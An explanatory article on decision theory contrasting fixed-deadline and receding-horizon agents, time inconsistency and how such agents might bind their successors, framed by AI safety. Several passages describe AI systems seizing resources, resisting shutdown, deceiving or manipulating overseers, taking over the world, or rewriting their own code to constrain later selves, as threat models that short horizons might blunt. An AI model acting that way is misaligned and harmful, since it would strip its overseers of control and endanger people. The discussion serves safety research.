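# Fixed Deadlines, Receding Horizons and the Successors an Agent Would Choose

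## What are a fixed deadline and a receding horizon?

In decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a firm or a chess program. Its horizon is the stretch of future time whose outcomes count in its choices. Economists and computer scientists often give their model agents a finite horizon, which can be fixed or receding. A fixed-deadline agent counts outcomes up to a set date and none after it. A receding-horizon agent always counts outcomes over the same length of time from the present, so its horizon moves forward as time passes.

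A fixed-deadline agent and a receding-horizon agent can both start out caring only about the next five seconds. Two seconds later, the fixed-deadline agent cares only about the three seconds that remain, while the receding-horizon agent cares about the next five, up to the seventh second. At the five-second mark, the fixed-deadline agent has nothing left to care about, but the receding-horizon agent still cares about the next five seconds.

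This pair of agents comes from a misunderstanding between two AI safety researchers, David Krueger and Rohin Shah. *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"* (Krueger, 2019) discusses the thesis that AI systems tend to become more like rational agents as their capabilities grow. In the comments, Krueger described a system with a finite horizon of a million years. He thought one might call it irrational because its preferences would be time-inconsistent, meaning that a plan that looked best to it now might not look best when the time came to act, though he thought it could still pursue its goals very competently. Shah saw nothing irrational in such a system. Krueger then asked about a horizon of 10⁻⁸ seconds, or of zero. Shah still considered the system rational at 10⁻⁸ seconds, though he found its preferences strange, and he pointed out that people also have time-limited wishes, such as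 eating ice cream in the next half hour. At zero, he said, the system would do nothing and was "basically a rock". Their definitions of a zero horizon also differed by one step, since Krueger's agent counted only the present step's reward and Shah's counted none.

The larger confusion cleared up when Krueger mentioned AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. Krueger had the impression that its finite-horizon versions have time-inconsistent preferences. Shah then realised that Krueger had meant an agent that always cares about the next five seconds, whereas Shah had been thinking of one that cares only about a single five-second period. (Shah wrote that his agent would care about nothing after seven seconds, but this is already true after five.) Most of their disagreement about rationality had come from discussing different agents, and Shah agreed that the kind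 with the moving horizon seemed "both less rational and less competently goal-directed".

### One phrase, two meanings

The usual vocabulary makes this mistake easy because people use "fixed horizon" for both a fixed date and a fixed length. In the comments under Armstrong's *'Dumb' AI observes and manipulates controllers* (2015), a user named V_V wrote that an agent which sums its utilities "up to a fixed time horizon" is not dynamically consistent (time-consistent). That is true if the horizon is a length but false if it is a date. Another forum contributor recommended a "short fixed horizon" for an AI that should earn as much money as it can until one day from now and then shut itself off. That horizon is a date, and the contributor wanted satellites and deep-space probes to determine when the day was over.

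The ambiguity remains in textbooks. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* defines a finite horizon planner as an agent that looks ahead a fixed finite number of stages, which sounds as if the agent always looks the same distance ahead. But its example is a doctor who has time for a test and then a treatment. After the test, the doctor has one stage left, so the example describes a deadline.

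Researchers who needed both concepts in one paper had to invent names for them. In *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, Hutter (2006) called them an agent's "lifetime" and a "moving horizon", and warned that a moving horizon can produce "agents that change their mind". In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) called them a "fixed lifetime" and a "constant horizon". The last name is the most misleading, because a constant horizon always extends the same distance ahead, so its end date keeps moving.

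### Rewards, steps and weights

We can state the difference exactly with numbers. Suppose an agent acts at steps 1, 2, 3 and so on, and at each step receives a reward, a number that measures how good that step's outcome is. Lattimore and Hutter describe the agent's attitude to time with a list of weights, one for each step. To value a plan, the agent multiplies each step's expected reward by that step's weight and adds up the results. The agent "cares about" a reward if its weight is above zero.

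Their model also allows the agent a different list at each decision step, so one formalism can describe both agents. Here *k* is the step of the decision and *t* is the step of the reward.

- For the receding-horizon agent, the weight is 1 if *t* − *k* < *H*, and 0 otherwise. *H* is the length of the window, the run of steps that the agent counts, with the present step included.
- For the fixed-deadline agent, the weight is 1 if *t* < *m*, and 0 otherwise. Here *m* is the first step that no longer counts.

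The present step *k* appears in the first rule but not in the second. With *H* = 3 and *m* = 4, both agents start by counting the rewards from steps 1 to 3. The table gives their weights on the rewards of the first five steps, in order, with a dash for a step that has already passed.

| Step of the decision | Receding horizon (*H* = 3) | Fixed deadline (*m* = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 |
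| 2 | –, 1, 1, 1, 0 | –, 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| 3 | –, –, 1, 1, 1 | –, –, 1, 0, 0 |
| 4 | –, –, –, 1, 1 | –, –, –, 0, 0 |
| 5 | –, –, –, –, 1 | –, –, –, –, 0 |

From step 4 on, the receding-horizon agent's window also covers steps beyond the fifth.

Suppose that a plan brings rewards of 1, 0, 2, 5 and 4. At step 1 both agents value it at 3. At step 2 the fixed-deadline agent values the remaining rewards at 2, while the receding-horizon agent values them at 7 because its window now includes the reward of 5 at step 4. At step 3 the values are 2 and 11. The fixed-deadline agent gives step 4 a weight of 0 at every step. The receding-horizon agent's weight on step 4 changes from 0 at step 1 to 1 from step 2 onwards, which is why its later preferences conflict with its earlier ones. Lattimore and Hutter prove that, of the two, only the fixed-deadline agent is time-consistent.

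An agent needs to know only *H* to apply the receding-horizon rule, but it must know the current date to apply the fixed-deadline rule. Krueger pointed out in his exchange with Shah that a real system has no direct access to the current time and must estimate it from past and present observations. A fixed-deadline agent whose clock ran slow would keep counting rewards after the deadline had passed.

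After its deadline, the fixed-deadline agent's weights are all zero, so every action looks equally good to it and its preferences do not determine what it will do. Lattimore and Hutter's definition excludes this case by requiring at least one positive weight on the present step or a later one.

An agent that gives a future time zero weight is indifferent to what happens then. A planning limit, by contrast, is a short look-ahead caused by limited computation or foresight. A chess program may search only six moves deep because it has no time to search further, even though its objective depends only on the outcome of the game. The textbook's term "planning horizon" covers both kinds of limit.

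### Selves, successors and binding

The receding-horizon agent's weights change from step to step, so it helps to treat each row of the table as a separate decision-maker, or self. A self is the agent at one time step, with its preferences at that step. The fixed-deadline agent also has many selves, but they all agree about the remaining steps.

A successor is whatever acts after the present self. It may be the agent's own later self, which takes over at the next step, a modified version, if the agent has changed its own code or values, or a separate agent that the present self has built. These cases can overlap. One commenter on *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"* argued that modifying oneself and constructing a successor are the same thing when the new agent is just an altered version of the old one. For example, a program that writes an improved copy of itself, starts the copy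 and then stops fits either description.

The most familiar examples of conflict between present and later selves come from people. Lattimore and Hutter cite the finding that many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but reverse that preference 30 days later, when the choice is between $100 today and $110 tomorrow. A naive planner with these preferences wrongly expects its later selves to follow its present plan, so on day 0 it expects to get the $110, but on day 30 it takes the $100. A sophisticated planner correctly predicts what its later selves will do, so it knows on day 0 that it will take the $100 unless something changes.

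The agent can bind its later selves, that is, restrict or alter them now so that they follow the present plan. Economists call this precommitment and the means a commitment device, such as a contract under which the bank will pay out only on day 31. Lattimore and Hutter observe that an agent that expects to be short-sighted for a while in the near future may gain by committing itself beforehand, even if it must give something up to do so.

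An agent can bind its later self by limiting that self's options or by changing what it wants. In *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that an artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI with broadly human-like competence, might do either. A person can lock a bank account but has no reliable way to stop wanting quick money. A program with access to its own code might be able to change its preferences as well as limit its options.

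### Why anyone would want a short horizon

AI safety researchers are interested in short horizons because they worry about long ones. Money, computing power and influence are useful for almost any distant goal, and so is staying switched on. An AI system that puts weight on the far future therefore has a reason to gather resources and resist shutdown. A system that puts little or no weight on the far future has much less reason to do either.

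In 2019 a forum contributor turned this thought into a proposal to give an AI a "half-life of utility" much shorter than a human being's. A result would lose half its weight for every half-life the AI had to wait for it. In the contributor's example, an AI with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible might find a way to take over the world within half a year, but results six months away would weigh so little that it would go on making paperclips in the ordinary way.

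The contributor roughly estimated the gain from a takeover at 10³⁰, or about 2¹⁰⁰, by starting with the Earth's mass of about 6 × 10²⁷ grams and adding a couple of orders of magnitude for the advantage of working undisturbed. That gain, 100 half-lives away, would count for about as much as one paperclip now. An AI with a half-life of one second would therefore ignore any takeover that needed much more than 100 seconds. The contributor argued that developers could safely study such a prototype and lengthen the half-life as their confidence grew.

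The estimate is not very sensitive to errors in the size of the prize, since a prize ten times larger adds only about three half-lives. Its weak point is the assumption that a takeover requires the AI to give something up now. One commenter replied that an AI would start a long plan anyway if it gave up nothing by starting, and that a chain of short plans, each yielding both paperclips and power, could also end in a takeover.

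Fading weights of this kind shrink by the same factor at each step, which economists call geometric or exponential discounting. An agent with these weights differs from both agents in the table. It is always about equally short-sighted, like the receding-horizon agent, but it does not change its mind. In Hutter's example, the weights shrink by 5% per step, so the agent can never plan more than about 10 to 20 steps ahead. Similar ideas have appeared with very different rates. *Continually-adjusted discounted preferences* mentions agent designs that discount by 90% per second or more. *We should probably install cheaply satisfied preferences within AIs* suggests a half-life of three years, so that half of all the utility an AI can get falls within the period in which people use it.

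The most extreme version gives no weight to later rewards. *Open Problems with Myopia*, a forum essay, considers agents of this kind. Deception often means giving up reward now to get more later, so such an agent ought to have no use for it. The essay's test case is a button that brings +1 in the current episode (one run of a task) and −10 in the next. An agent that counts only the current episode should press it, but the essay explains that it might refrain if it believes its predecessor reasoned just as it does. Pressing would then suggest that the predecessor pressed too, leaving the agent with −9, while refraining would suggest a total of 0. So even with a horizon of one episode, an agent's choice can depend on how it thinks about its other selves.

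Short horizons also make an AI less useful. Shah doubted that anyone would build a very capable AI with a horizon of 10⁻⁸ seconds, because people have longer-lasting preferences and will want systems that serve them. In the comments under Armstrong's post, V_V suggested dividing the work into tasks. An AI that writes news stories needs to plan only one story at a time, and if it plans no further, it cannot give up reward on today's story to manipulate its editors for the sake of tomorrow's. V_V also counted dynamic inconsistency itself as a protection against unwanted long-term strategies. The reply was that inconsistency is unstable, and that something else would have to maintain it.

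That reply rests on a claim about what a short-sighted agent does when it gains some power over its successors. An agent that could rewrite its own code, or build another agent to continue its work, would no longer have to accept the later selves its design would otherwise produce. Which successor would a fixed-deadline agent choose, and which would a receding-horizon agent choose?

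## Why does a moving window set an agent against its later selves?

An agent has a reason to change its later selves only if they would otherwise act against its present plan. Whether they would do so depends on how its weights shift from one step to the next. Economists had worked out the simplest case by the 1950s.

### Weights that depend only on delay

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined a person with a fixed stock of goods who decides today how much to consume on each future date. He noticed that a date can matter to this person because of its distance from today or its place in the calendar. Strotz might look forward to drinking champagne on 26 September because the day is near or because it is his birthday. Only the weight he gives the day for its nearness changes as it approaches.

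Strotz then let the person reconsider the plan later, with no new information. He proved that, when the weights depend only on delay, the person is sure to keep to the original plan only under exponential discounting. He called this the "harmony case".

Suppose that in 1956 the person decides how to divide some consumption between 1957 and 1958. If each year of delay multiplies the weight by 0.9, then 1957 has a weight of 0.9 and 1958 a weight of 0.81. A year later the weights are 1 and 0.9, so 1958 still counts for nine-tenths as much as 1957 and the person divides the consumption in the same way. Any other pattern of weights changes this proportion for at least some pair of dates. Ekeland and Lazrak (2008), in *Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent*, note that unless the discounting is exponential, the rate at which a person would trade consumption between two future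 dates generally changes just because time has passed.

The receding-horizon agent's weights depend only on delay, and they are not exponential. In a footnote, Strotz described a horizon that moves forward with the present as a weight that drops to zero beyond a certain delay. In 1956, a person who cares only about the present year and the next gives 1958 no weight and plans to leave nothing for it. In 1957, the same person gives 1957 and 1958 equal weight and wants to split what is left between them.

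Strotz's result does not apply to the fixed-deadline agent because its weights depend on the date, as in the birthday example. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes a related result by the economist Yoram Halevy. It relies on an assumption called invariance, which means that someone who prefers one thing in two days to another in five must still have that preference tomorrow, with the delays counted from tomorrow. Together with time consistency, invariance implies that adding the same delay to both options never changes a preference. The receding-horizon agent satisfies only invariance, the fixed-deadline agent satisfies only time consistency, and exponential discounting satisfies both.

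### The general condition

Strotz gave every self the same weights, shifted forward in time. Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, let each self have any list of weights and asked which lists are time-consistent, meaning that in every possible environment all the selves have the same best plans. They proved that this holds exactly when each self's weights on the remaining steps are a positive constant multiple of the first self's weights on those steps. Write *d*(*k*, *t*) for the weight that self *k* puts on the reward of step *t*. The condition is that for each *k* there is a number *α* > 0 such that

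*d*(*k*, *t*) = *α* × *d*(1, *t*) for every step *t* from *k* onwards.

The number *α* may differ from one self to another, but it must be the same for all of one self's remaining steps.

One direction of the proof is short. If self 5's weights on the remaining steps are all twice self 1's, then self 5 values every plan for those steps twice as much as self 1 does. Doubling the value of every plan doesn't change their ranking, so both selves choose the same plan.

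Conversely, Lattimore and Hutter show that if two selves' weights are not multiples of each other, the selves differ on some choice between a reward of *r* at one step and a reward of 1 at a later step. Suppose first that self 1 gives the later step a positive weight and self *k* gives it none. With *r* = 0, self 1 strictly prefers the later reward while self *k* is indifferent, so their sets of best plans differ. The same test works if the roles are reversed.

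The two selves may also care about the same steps in different proportions. For example, self 1 might give the two steps weights of 1 and 0.5, while self *k* gives them 1 and 0.8. Lattimore and Hutter set *r* halfway between the ratios 0.5 and 0.8, at 0.65. Self 1 values the early reward at 0.65 and the later one at 0.5, so it plans to take the early reward. Self *k* values them at 0.65 and 0.8, so it waits. Such an *r* exists whenever the proportions differ, because there is always a number between two different ratios.

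Of the two agents in the earlier table, only the fixed-deadline agent meets this condition. With *H* = 3, the receding-horizon agent's self 1 gives steps 2, 3 and 4 the weights 1, 1 and 0, and its self 2 gives them 1, 1 and 1. Steps 2 and 3 require *α* = 1, but no multiple of 0 equals 1, so the condition fails at step 4. The fixed-deadline agent's self 1 and self 2 both give these steps the weights 1, 1 and 0, so the condition holds with *α* = 1. It also holds for every later self, because none of them changes any weight.

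Strotz's result follows from the theorem. If weights depend only on delay, self 2's weight on step *t* + 1 equals self 1's weight on step *t*, because each step is equally far from the self that weighs it. By the theorem, self 2's weight on step *t* + 1 is also *α* times self 1's weight on that step. So each of self 1's weights is *α* times the next one, which is exponential discounting.

The theorem also shows that a horizon can move without causing conflict. Suppose every self gives step *t* the weight 1/(*t*(*t* + 1)), one of the examples in Hutter's earlier work. At step 10, half of the agent's remaining weight lies on the next 10 steps, counting the present one, and at step 100 half of it lies on the next 100. The agent looks further ahead as it ages, yet it never changes its mind, because the relative weight of any two steps stays fixed.

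A receding-horizon agent can disagree with its later selves because each self's window ends one step later than the previous one's. Self 2 counts every remaining step that self 1 counts, plus step *H* + 1. The two agree about any choice that affects only the steps up to *H*. They can disagree only when a choice trades reward on those steps for reward on step *H* + 1, which self 1 ignores and self 2 values in full. Strotz compared a person over time to a family of brothers in which the oldest always divides the income from an estate. Each brother who takes charge has his own view of how much the others should get, so the current head cannot count on the next one to keep to his division.

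### A prize that keeps growing

Lattimore and Hutter illustrate the conflict with a prize that an agent can take only once. The prize is worth 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3 and so on, so it always grows but never reaches 1. At each step the agent can take the prize or wait, and waiting gives no reward.

Suppose a receding-horizon agent with *H* = 2 is a naive planner. At step 1 it can take a prize worth 1/2 or wait for one worth 2/3 at step 2, so it waits, planning to take the prize at step 2. At step 2, its window also includes step 3, where the prize is worth 3/4, so it waits again. A fixed-deadline agent whose last counted step is 5 faces the same prizes.

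| Step | Prize now | Prize at next step | Receding horizon (*H* = 2) | Last counted step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | waits, plans to take it at step 2 | waits, plans to take it at step 5 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 3/4 | waits, plans to take it at step 3 | waits, plans to take it at step 5 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 4/5 | waits, plans to take it at step 4 | waits, plans to take it at step 5 |
| 4 | 4/5 | 5/6 | waits, plans to take it at step 5 | waits, plans to take it at step 5 |
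| 5 | 5/6 | 6/7 | waits, plans to take it at step 6 | takes 5/6 |

The receding-horizon agent waits forever and gets nothing, though its first self wanted 2/3 and could have had at least 1/2. The fixed-deadline agent makes one plan and carries it out. At step 5 it could wait for 6/7, but it has given step 6 no weight from the start.

A longer window does not help the naive agent. With *H* = 1,000, it plans at step 1 to take the prize at step 1,000, when it will be worth 1000/1001. At step 2 it plans to take it at step 1,001. Because the prize always grows, the agent always plans to take it at the last step of the window. For any *H* of 2 or more, that step is always in the future, so the agent never takes the prize.

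Lattimore and Hutter compare this agent with an exponential discounter, which does take the prize. If each step of delay multiplies the weight by 0.9, waiting from step 1 to step 2 raises the discounted value from 1/2 to 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6, so the agent waits. It waits again at step 2, since 0.9 × 3/4 = 0.675 is slightly more than 2/3. At step 3 waiting would give 0.9 × 4/5 = 0.72, which is less than 3/4, so it takes the prize, as it had planned to do since step 1.

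An agent can also fail to get the prize even when all its selves agree. In an earlier version of the example, Hutter considered an agent that adds up rewards with equal weights and no end date. Taking the prize one step later is always better for this agent, so it has no best plan and may wait forever. Lattimore and Hutter rule such cases out of their theorems by assuming that the value an agent can still gain after step *t* shrinks to zero as *t* grows, whatever it does.

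Endless postponement is a familiar pattern, though the rising prize may look contrived. Strotz remarked that people whose weights rose with delay would save for a planned expenditure and keep putting it off, which he called "miserliness". In Lattimore and Hutter's example, the weights are flat within the window, but the growing prize has the same effect.

Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation*, observed postponement in a simulated agent. At each step the agent could take a reward of 4 or move one step along a path that paid 1,000 after six steps in a row. It knew the environment exactly and planned with a tree search, which samples possible sequences of actions. With exponential discounting, at all ten rates tested, the agent always took the action it had planned a step earlier. The experimenters also tested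 eleven degrees of steepness of hyperbolic discounting, in which the weight on a reward falls steeply with delay at first and then more slowly. At one of these settings, the agent planned at every step to take the 4 now and start along the path next. It never started, and it collected 792 in 200 steps, while an agent that always kept to the path collected 33,000.

The steepness at which this happened should not carry much weight. Under the formula and rewards that Lamont and colleagues give, that agent should have valued starting at once at about 100 and taking the 4 first at about 89, so it should not have delayed. The result is a more reliable guide to how a procrastinating planner behaves than to when one will appear.

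*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) describes time inconsistency as "an artifact of bad planning", since the agent wrongly anticipates its own actions. This fits the naive agent, which would have a reason to take the prize early if it predicted the endless waiting. But predicting correctly doesn't change the weights. Self 1 would still want the prize at step 2, and self 2 would still prefer to wait for step 3 if it could rely on self 3 to take it.

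### How much can the conflict cost?

Lattimore and Hutter also bound how much an agent can lose through inconsistency. This loss, or regret, is the value of the first self's best plan minus the value of what the agent gets when each self follows its own best plan in turn, both calculated with the first self's weights. In the rising-prize example with *H* = 2, the regret is 2/3 − 0 = 2/3.

Their bound depends on how far the weights of neighbouring selves differ. To find the distance between self 1 and self 2, take the difference between their weights on each step from step 2 onwards, ignore the signs and add up the results. The regret cannot exceed the sum of these distances from one self to the next, up to the point where the first self has nothing left to care about. (In the general form, the sum can stop earlier if the first self's remaining value is small, and the bound then includes that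 remainder.)

The proof compares the first self's best plan with the actual outcome, changing the weights one self at a time. Replacing self 1's weights with self 2's changes the comparison by at most the distance between the two sets of weights, because every reward lies between 0 and 1. Under self 2's weights, self 2's best plan is worth at least as much as self 1's plan. Repeating these two steps for each later self adds up the distances.

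The bound is useful when the weights hardly change. Suppose an agent discounts by 10% per step but, to save computation, considers only 50 steps, including the present one. Each time the window moves, it adds one step, whose weight is at most 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, when discounted from the first self's time. Over 50 moves these weights add up to about 0.05, while the total value available to the first self is almost 10. Rounding errors in the weights do little harm for the same reason. Lattimore and Hutter add that game-playing programs with a short search depth are seldom seriously inconsistent, presumably because most strategic games do not reward waiting as the growing prize does.

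For the receding-horizon agent, the new step enters with a weight of 1 instead of 0.005. The step that leaves the window has already passed, so it does not count. Each move therefore adds 1 to the bound. The first self cares about *H* steps and has nothing left at stake after *H* moves, so the bound is *H*. But a reward is never more than 1, so the first self could not have gained more than *H* anyway, and the bound does not limit its loss any further.

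A simple argument gives a slightly tighter bound. The first self carries out the first step of its own plan and gets that step's reward whatever its successors do, so at most *H* − 1 is at risk. With *H* = 2, the loss can come very close to this limit of 1. If the prize starts at 0.99 and rises gradually towards 1, the naive agent still waits for ever and loses more than 0.99.

Lattimore and Hutter construct a case in which the loss almost reaches the general bound, so the bound can't be improved much. Each self ignores the present step's reward and gives full weight to the steps after it, up to a final date. The agent can start a stream of rewards at any step, and the stream is slightly better if it starts later. Self 1 plans to start it at step 2, but every later self prefers to wait one more step, so the agent collects almost nothing.

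Time inconsistency also matters in reinforcement learning, which trains agents through rewards. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) reports that a time-consistent method outperforms an earlier time-inconsistent one by Fedus and colleagues.

### When the window is one step long

An agent with *H* = 1 counts only the present step's reward. Its selves are formally inconsistent because self 1 gives step 2 a weight of 0, self 2 gives it a weight of 1, and multiplying by a positive constant can't turn one into the other. For *H* = 1, the general formula for Lattimore and Hutter's bound gives 1.

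Yet the actual regret is always 0. Self 1 gets the best reward it can at step 1 and is indifferent to every later choice, so whatever self 2 does is part of one of self 1's best plans. Under the definition of time consistency, this is still a difference, because self 1 would accept plans that self 2 rejects. But self 1 would not give up any reward to change what self 2 does, so the two are not in conflict.

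This makes the one-step agent oddly successful with the growing prize. It compares 1/2 with nothing and takes 1/2 at step 1, while a naive agent with a window of 1,000 steps gets nothing. A self can have a plan that its successors might overturn only if the window covers at least one step beyond the present.

### When the world ends inside the window

The theorem requires selves to agree in every possible environment, so weights that fail it may still cause no disagreement in a particular one. Suppose the rewards stop after step 10 and the agent has *H* = 10. Every self then gives a weight of 1 to every remaining step that can have a reward. The selves still weight the steps after step 10 differently, but the rewards there are all zero. The agent therefore behaves exactly like a fixed-deadline agent that counts the rewards up to step 10.

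If the end lies beyond the first window, the conflict lasts until a window reaches the end. Suppose the last chance to take the growing prize comes at step 5, with *H* = 2. The naive agent waits through steps 1 to 4 and takes 5/6 at step 5. It does as well as the fixed-deadline agent in the table, but its first self would have preferred 2/3 at step 2, because it counted only steps 1 and 2. Selves 4 and 5 agree with each other because both their windows reach the end. Similarly, if the period under study ends at time *T*, the analysis in Strotz's footnote on moving horizons applies only until *T* − *H*, when a horizon of length *H* reaches the end.

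Now suppose the end is uncertain. The prize has a 10% chance of disappearing at each step, and the naive agent with *H* = 2 knows this. It multiplies next step's prize by 0.9, as the exponential discounter did, so it waits at steps 1 and 2 and takes 3/4 at step 3 if the prize is still there. The risk stops the endless waiting, but self 2 still overrules self 1, which had planned to take the prize at step 2.

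## What does a receding-horizon agent do if it foresees the conflict but cannot bind?

Unlike the naive agent, a sophisticated planner would not wait forever for the growing prize. If it cannot bind its successors, it controls only its own next action, and it must choose that action knowing how its later selves will respond.

An agent that foresees the conflict can avoid some losses even if it cannot bind itself. In a forum debate, one writer warned that a person who discounts non-exponentially may pay a dollar in 2008 to swap option B in 2010 for option A in 2011, then pay another dollar in 2009 to swap back. A commenter replied that in 2008 the person would foresee the second swap and keep the first dollar.

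### The best plan one will follow

According to Strotz, a person who cannot precommit should reject every plan that a later self would abandon and look for "the best plan among those that he will actually follow". He called this the "strategy of consistent planning".

Suppose a receding-horizon agent with *H* = 2 can take a reward of 0.5 at step 1 or wait. If it waits, it can take 0.8 at step 2 or 0.9 at step 3. Self 1 counts steps 1 and 2, so it would prefer to wait and take 0.8. But self 2 counts steps 2 and 3, so it will wait for 0.9, which self 1 does not count. Waiting is therefore worth nothing to self 1, and it takes 0.5.

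Working back from the last choice to the first is called backward induction. Lattimore and Hutter illustrate it with an agent whose weights are less regular. Self 1 gives steps 1, 2 and 3 the weights 2, 1 and 2, while self 2 gives steps 2 and 3 the weights 3 and 1. At step 1 the agent can take a reward of 4 and stop, or take 1 and go on. If it goes on, self 2 can take 3 at step 2, or take 1 at step 2 and 3 at step 3.

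Self 1 values stopping at 8, going on with an impatient self 2 at 5, and going on with a patient self 2 at 9. Self 2 values being impatient at 9 and being patient at 6, so it will be impatient. Self 1 foresees this and stops, because it values stopping at 8 and going on with an impatient self 2 at only 5.

An option that a sophisticated agent never takes can still change what it does. In the example with *H* = 2, self 1 takes 0.5 only because the 0.9 would tempt self 2. Without the 0.9, self 1 would wait and self 2 would take 0.8. If all the agent's selves shared one list of weights, removing an option it had rejected would not change its choice, because its ranking of the others would stay the same.

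Lattimore and Hutter use this fact to prove that backward induction is not equivalent to ordinary reward maximisation. In their example, the environment randomly puts the agent either in the game above or in a copy where the reward of 3 that tempts self 2 is only 1. The sophisticated agent stops in the original game and continues in the copy, and no single list of weights reproduces this behaviour.

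Strotz's paper also contained a formula for the sophisticated planner's consumption. Tyson (2006) reports in *Management of a Capital Stock by Strotz's Naive Planner* that economists soon found this part of the analysis defective. Pollak in 1968, Peleg and Yaari in 1973 and Goldman in 1980 worked on a replacement. Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) explain in *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes* that Peleg and Yaari treated each decision period as a separate player in a game.

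Lattimore and Hutter adopt the same idea. In their game, the agent's self at each step is a separate player, who chooses only that step's action and ranks the outcomes by that step's weights. The solution is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each self. No self can gain by being the only one to depart from its strategy, even at points the game would never reach if everyone kept to theirs.

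### Two ways to take the growing prize

Suppose first that the prize worth 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3 and so on can be taken no later than step 5. A sophisticated agent with *H* = 2 can reason backwards. Self 5 will take the prize, so self 4 will wait for self 5 to do so. Self 3 counts only steps 3 and 4 and knows that self 4 will wait, so it takes the prize. Self 2 therefore waits for self 3. Self 1 counts only steps 1 and 2, so it would get nothing by waiting and takes 1/2 at once.

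If the last chance comes at step 6, then by the same reasoning selves 6, 4 and 2 would take the prize and selves 5, 3 and 1 would wait.

| Agent | Last chance at step 5 | Last chance at step 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Naive, *H* = 2 | 5/6 at step 5 | 6/7 at step 6 |
| Sophisticated, *H* = 2 | 1/2 at step 1 | 2/3 at step 2 |
| Fixed deadline, last chance included | 5/6 at step 5 | 6/7 at step 6 |

By self 1's weights, however, the naive agent's larger prize is worth 0, and the sophisticated agent's smaller one is worth 1/2 or 2/3.

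There is no last chance to take the prize, so the agent cannot reason backwards from a final step. But each self needs to know only what the next one will do. If the next self will take the prize, the present self should wait, because the prize will have grown. If the next self will wait, the present self must take the prize now or get nothing within its window. So takers and waiters alternate, and Lattimore and Hutter find exactly two subgame-perfect equilibria. In one, the agent takes the prize at any odd step it reaches, and in the other, at any even step.

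In the odd-step equilibrium, self 1 takes 1/2 because it expects self 2 to wait. If the game got that far, self 2 would wait, because it would expect self 3 to take 3/4.

In the even-step equilibrium, self 1 waits for self 2 to take 2/3. Self 2 would rather have 3/4 at step 3, but it expects self 3 to wait for self 4, whose prize of 4/5 lies outside self 2's window. So self 2 takes 2/3.

Self 1 prefers the even-step equilibrium, which gives it 2/3 instead of 1/2. Getting 2/3 at step 2 was its favourite plan from the start, so here it does as well with foresight alone as it could by binding. Lattimore and Hutter suggest that self 1 can choose between the equilibria because it moves first.

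But self 1 gets its 2/3 only if self 2 treats the choice of equilibrium as settled. At step 2, self 2 is the first of the remaining movers, and it prefers the odd-step equilibrium, in which self 3 takes 3/4. If every self chose afresh in this way, the agent would wait forever, like the naive agent. Lattimore and Hutter call the problem of how players choose an equilibrium "surprisingly understudied" and see it as another reason to use time-consistent weights.

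With a longer window, the takers are *H* steps apart, and there are *H* equilibria. If *H* = 1,000, self 1 gets 1000/1001 in the best equilibrium and 1/2 in the worst.

### Does an equilibrium always exist?

Lattimore and Hutter prove that at least one subgame-perfect equilibrium exists for any weights and any environment that meet their assumptions. The proof requires finitely many possible actions and observations at each step, in addition to the conditions on rewards that their other theorems share. A receding-horizon agent always meets the condition that the value still to be gained shrinks to zero, because its window is finite.

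The proof first cuts the game short by setting all rewards after some step to zero, so that backward induction produces an equilibrium. Doing this for every cut-off gives an infinite sequence of equilibria. There are only finitely many actions at step 1, so infinitely many of these equilibria must have the same first action. Of those, infinitely many must also prescribe the same responses at step 2. Continuing in this way defines a strategy for every self.

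No self can gain by departing from the resulting strategies. If one could, it could also gain in a game with a late enough cut-off, because the rewards after the cut-off would hardly matter to it. But this is impossible, because the strategies for that game form an equilibrium.

The growing prize illustrates the construction. Games that end at an odd step produce the odd-step equilibrium, and games that end at an even step produce the even-step one. The full sequence alternates between the two and never settles, but the odd and even subsequences each settle.

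The proof depends on the number of actions being finite. Building on an example by Peleg and Yaari, Gul and Pesendorfer show that consistent planning may have no solution with infinitely many choices. Suppose self 2 will do what self 1 wants only if self 1 leaves it more than 10 grams of gold, and self 1 wants to leave as little as possible. If gold is infinitely divisible, self 1 has no best choice, because there is no smallest amount above 10 grams.

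### When foresight makes no difference

Foresight makes a large difference in the prize example but can make none in a standard model of saving. Suppose an agent eats a cake over many steps, and its utility from each portion is the logarithm of the portion's size, so doubling a portion always adds the same utility. With *H* = 2, each self adds the logarithms of the two portions in its window, which is equivalent to ranking plans by the product of those portions.

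The naive self 1 plans to eat half now and leave half for step 2, because equal portions give the largest product. But self 2 splits the remaining half equally between steps 2 and 3, so the agent eats 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8 and so on.

The sophisticated self 1 knows that self 2 will eat only half of what it receives. If self 1 eats a share *x*, the product is *x*(1 − *x*)/2, rather than the *x*(1 − *x*) that the naive self expects. Halving every product doesn't change which *x* is best, so the sophisticated self also eats half. Both agents eat the same amounts, although the naive one wrongly expects self 2 to eat everything it receives.

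Pollak discovered this coincidence in 1968. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* describes the common plan as "effectively consistent", because an agent with one unchanging utility function could have chosen it. In the cake example, that agent would be an exponential discounter with logarithmic utility and no end date, whose weights halve at each step. It would also eat half of the remaining cake each time, so an observer who saw only the eating could not tell the agents apart.

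Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper (2024), in *Who Saves More, the Naive or the Sophisticated Agent?*, generalise Pollak's result to a family of utility functions with a parameter *θ*, which measures how strongly the agent prefers even consumption over time. Logarithmic utility is the case *θ* = 1. They prove that, whenever the weights are time-inconsistent, the sophisticated agent saves a larger share than the naive one if *θ* is above 1 and a smaller share if it is below 1. The exception is the last two periods, when both save the same share.

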